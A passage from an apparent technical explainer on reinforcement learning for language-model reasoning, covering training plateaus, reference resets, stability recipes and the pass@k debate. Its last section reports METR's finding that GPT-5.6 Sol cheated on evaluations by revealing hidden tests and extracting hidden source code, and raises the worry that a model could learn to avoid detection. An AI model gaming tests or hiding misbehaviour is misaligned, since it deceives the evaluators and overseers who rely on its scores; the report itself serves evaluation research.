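Batch size changes how an algorithm searches, but it doesn't change which policies the model can represent. If 0.610 were the highest success rate that the 8-billion-parameter model could reach, a larger batch couldn't have raised it to 0.645. The first plateau was therefore a limit of the training recipe, and the second may be one too. (The higher ceilings for longer responses and for Scout are weaker evidence, because both changes make new policies available.)

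The fitted curve also levels off by design, so it can't predict a later rise. In the earlier example with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, a saturating curve fitted to the first 500 updates would have a ceiling near 0.90, the level of the long plateau. The forecast would be accurate for hundreds of updates, even though the optimum is 1.

The shape of the fitted curve near its ceiling doesn't match the theory of plain policy gradient. In the longest run, $B=1.7$, so doubling the compute leaves about 31% of the remaining gap to the ceiling. Mei and colleagues' theorem for exact gradients limits the long-run rate to $1/t$, so doubling the number of updates would leave about half of the gap. The theorem doesn't apply to ScaleRL, which uses AdamW and shared weights, but the curve's good fit isn't evidence that the run was converging in the way the theorem describes.

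### ProRL and reference resets

NVIDIA's ProRL method tests the effect of continuing training well past the usual stopping point. *Scaling Up RL* (2025), an NVIDIA report on such training, describes eight consecutive runs that started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The model trained on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instruction following. Training took roughly three weeks on 32 GPUs, or about 16,000 GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues put ProRL's length at about 2,000 updates, and a later version ran for 3,000.

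NVIDIA's researchers used GRPO with a KL penalty of strength 0.0001. They found that the penalty came to dominate the objective as the policy moved away from its reference, which made further updates smaller. When results on held-out problems stalled or got worse, they replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the model. They also reset the optimiser by clearing AdamW's running averages.

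The clearest evidence for resetting comes from the first two runs. When the researchers extended the first run, its score on programming problems dropped sharply. When they instead reset the reference and the optimiser and left the other settings unchanged, scores continued to improve. This comparison can't separate the effect of the new reference from that of the cleared optimiser. Several later runs also changed the training data, the reward, the number of responses per prompt or the maximum length, so they don't isolate the effect of resetting.

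The NVIDIA result is consistent with Huang and colleagues' case for resets, but it doesn't test their theorem or their step bounds. The theorem requires very accurate rounds, and the bounds use a penalty roughly 10,000 times stronger than NVIDIA's.

The trained model's average scores were higher than the starting model's by 14.7 points in mathematics, 13.9 in programming, 25.1 in science, 18.1 in instruction following and 54.8 on logic puzzles. Part of the logic-puzzle gain came from formatting. The starting model often boxed its answers when the prompt asked for answer tags, so it failed even easy problems. On harder kinds of puzzle, the trained model often made no meaningful progress.

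*BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the later version of ProRL levelled off after 3,000 updates and got worse with further training. Continuing from that checkpoint with 512 responses per prompt instead of 16 raised performance again, so this plateau wasn't a global optimum either.

They explain the improvement by analyzing a single update to a single token choice. Correct tokens that the policy samples gain probability and incorrect ones lose it, both of which help. The effect on tokens it doesn't sample can help or hurt, but shrinks as the number of samples grows. A simpler explanation is that larger samples are more likely to include rare successes. If the policy solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 16 responses contain no success 98% of the time, compared with 60% for 512 responses. Khatri and colleagues found little effect from varying the number of responses per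 prompt between 8 and 32, but they kept the total batch fixed and didn't test anything near 512.

### How developers keep long runs stable

The recipes below differ in almost every way that matters to the proofs. Khatri and colleagues re-ran the DeepSeek and MiniMax recipes on their own model and data, so those rows describe the re-runs, not the companies' original runs.

| Recipe | Limit on probability ratios | KL penalty | Stale data | Outcome |
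|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's GRPO, re-run by Khatri and colleagues | Clipped to 0.8–1.2 | None | Eight updates per batch | Unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours |
| MiniMax-M1's, re-run by Khatri and colleagues | CISPO: upper cap, gradient kept | None | Several updates per batch | Stable, close to its forecast |
| ScaleRL | CISPO | None | Training at most eight updates ahead of generation | Stable for 100,000 GPU-hours |
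| NVIDIA's, from *Scaling Up RL* | Clipped to 0.8–1.4 | 0.0001, with resets | Four updates per batch | Sharp drop in the first run, recovery after a reset |

Different starting models may explain the disagreement over the KL penalty. *Scaling Up RL* argues that removing the penalty suits models without supervised fine-tuning, while a model that already reasons coherently benefits from staying near its reference. But Khatri and colleagues also began with supervised fine-tuning on reasoning examples, and their runs were stable without a penalty.

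Cutting off responses at a maximum length caused many of the failures in Khatri and colleagues' training runs, and none of the proofs accounts for it. A cut-off response usually has no final answer to check. When 10–15% of responses were cut off, at a batch size of 768, training typically became unstable and didn't recover without intervention. In the ScaleRL runs with 8 billion parameters, the share stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. Khatri and colleagues recommend monitoring this share as a warning sign. They found entropy less useful, because runs with batch sizes of 768 and 2,048 had almost the same entropy at each update but very different results.

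Limits on stale data don't carry over between recipes. In one of the runs where Khatri and colleagues reversed a single choice in their recipe, training with eight updates per batch at a learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ stayed stable for 16,000 GPU-hours. Song and colleagues' GRPO run with the same settings collapsed after 64 updates. GSPO, which applies one probability ratio to the whole response, collapsed several times in Khatri and colleagues' experiments. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the smaller model but not for Scout, and they never found the cause of the collapses.

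*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report for a later DeepSeek model, describes a different remedy, which is to drop a response from the update if its advantage is negative and the current policy has moved too far from the one that produced it. DeepSeek reasons that a model learns most from its own mistakes, and that mistakes it would no longer make can mislead it. DeepSeek reports that this made training more stable in some situations. But dropping only negative responses biases the gradient, so theorems that assume unbiased estimates no longer apply.

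### New solutions or more reliable old ones

Higher reward can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers distinguish the two using pass@$k$, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model's success rate on a problem is $p$, its probability of solving that problem at least once in $k$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$.

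Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models caught up and usually overtook them when both had many attempts. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, trained with GRPO, on 821 competition problems not used in its training.

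| Updates | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After 450 updates, the model was nearly three times as likely to solve a problem on one attempt, but with 256 attempts it solved about 43 fewer problems than the starting model. Of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, the starting model solved 23 at least once, and a trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Yue and colleagues also checked reasoning by hand, since a model can guess a numerical answer. For five of six very hard AIME problems that the starting model had solved, at least one of its responses had valid reasoning.

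For a tabular policy with exact gradients and 0-or-1 rewards, pass@$k$ can't fall, because no problem's success rate falls. So the decline must involve something this theory leaves out, such as shared weights or sampling noise. In the earlier example of two prompts whose success rates go from 50% each to 99% and 5%, pass@10 falls from 99.9% to about 70%, even though average reward rises. Pass@$k$ falls because the success rate on harder problems falls. Repeating the same correct solution to a problem doesn't lower pass@$k$ on that problem.

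In Yue and colleagues' experiments, sampling more randomly to restore the starting model's entropy didn't close the gap. Increasing the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 helped but didn't close it either. Adding a KL penalty left pass@1 about the same and made pass@128 much worse, which is surprising because the penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model.

The decline isn't universal. In their comparison of six algorithms, PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ had a pass@256 0.1 to 0.6 points higher than the starting model's on the same 821 problems. Small differences can also look more decisive than they are. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' report, calls its evidence decisive after the pass@64 of a trained Qwen3-14B fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so on a 30-problem test the difference would be one problem.

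The strongest reply to Yue and colleagues is *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026). It follows the problems that a model failed to solve in 256 attempts before training. A meaningful share of them became solvable during ordinary training, but other problems became unsolvable, and those losses increasingly hid the gains in the total. The paper blames overtraining on problems that the model can already solve. Raising a problem's success rate slightly changes its pass@$k$ at a rate of

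$$k(1-p)^{k-1}.$$

For $k=256$, this is about 198 at a success rate of 0.1% and about $4\times10^{-13}$ at 12.5%. Further training on a problem with a 12.5% success rate adds almost nothing to pass@256, but it can still reduce performance on other problems through the shared weights.

Some problems may appear newly solvable by chance. A model with a 0.2% success rate on a problem fails all 256 attempts about 60% of the time, and a second set of 256 attempts would include at least one success about 40% of the time without any training. The paper's second experiment, which avoids this difficulty, restricted updates to the problems with the lowest success rates, and pass@256 on difficult benchmarks rose above the starting model's. This is good evidence that the decline comes from how developers train models and not from a general limit of policy gradients.

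The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied reinforcement learning directly to a pretraining checkpoint and improved both pass@1 and pass@32. When the model was first trained on worked solutions, that supervised stage raised pass@32 substantially, and the reinforcement learning that followed lowered it slightly. The researchers suggest that the supervised stage had already shown the model solutions to the same questions, which left less to discover.

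*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) defends the opposing view that ordinary training mainly reweights responses the starting model already samples. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tests how much this explains. Making Qwen3-4B-Base favour its own likely responses more strongly didn't consistently reproduce the gains of GRPO training on AIME. But replacing about 4% of the starting model's tokens with the trained model's choices recovered 90.5% of the gain, with a higher pass@256 than the trained model's. Most of the gain therefore came from a few token choices that the starting model wouldn't usually make, and it didn't require the loss of variety that came with training.

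Part of the disagreement is about what counts as new behaviour. A softmax policy gives every possible response some probability, so in principle the starting model can produce any solution. If training raises a success rate from one in a million to one in two, it has only changed the probabilities of responses the model could already produce, yet the starting model would have needed about a million attempts to find a solution. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, calls the debate unresolved. It concludes that training mostly sharpens the model's choices on problems it already solves, but may produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability.

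### Production models that exploit scorers

A released model can also score well without solving the task. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in June that it had detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses strategies that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions contained code to reveal the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

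METR was estimating the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for software tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended mainly on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
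| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and says the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post, although METR says their review didn't change its conclusions. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI also acknowledges cases of cheating in its documentation for the model.

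The evidence doesn't establish that the model converged to the optimum of a flawed reward, like the exploit in the earlier illustration. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the rewards it used, so outsiders can't tell whether training rewarded such behaviour. The model might have learned to cheat from exploitable training tasks, or the behaviour might have carried over from pretraining without being rewarded. Even if training did reward cheating, a test of the finished model measures its behaviour at only one checkpoint, so it can't show whether the cheating rate was rising, falling or steady when OpenAI stopped training.

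Published training reports do little to fill this gap. Khatri and colleagues point out that developers often describe their recipes without the experiments that would justify them, and they rarely report failed runs, so the published record probably makes large-scale training look more stable than it is. A low cheating rate in a future model would also be hard to interpret. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to detect, but warned that a model that visibly misbehaved much less might have learned to avoid detection.
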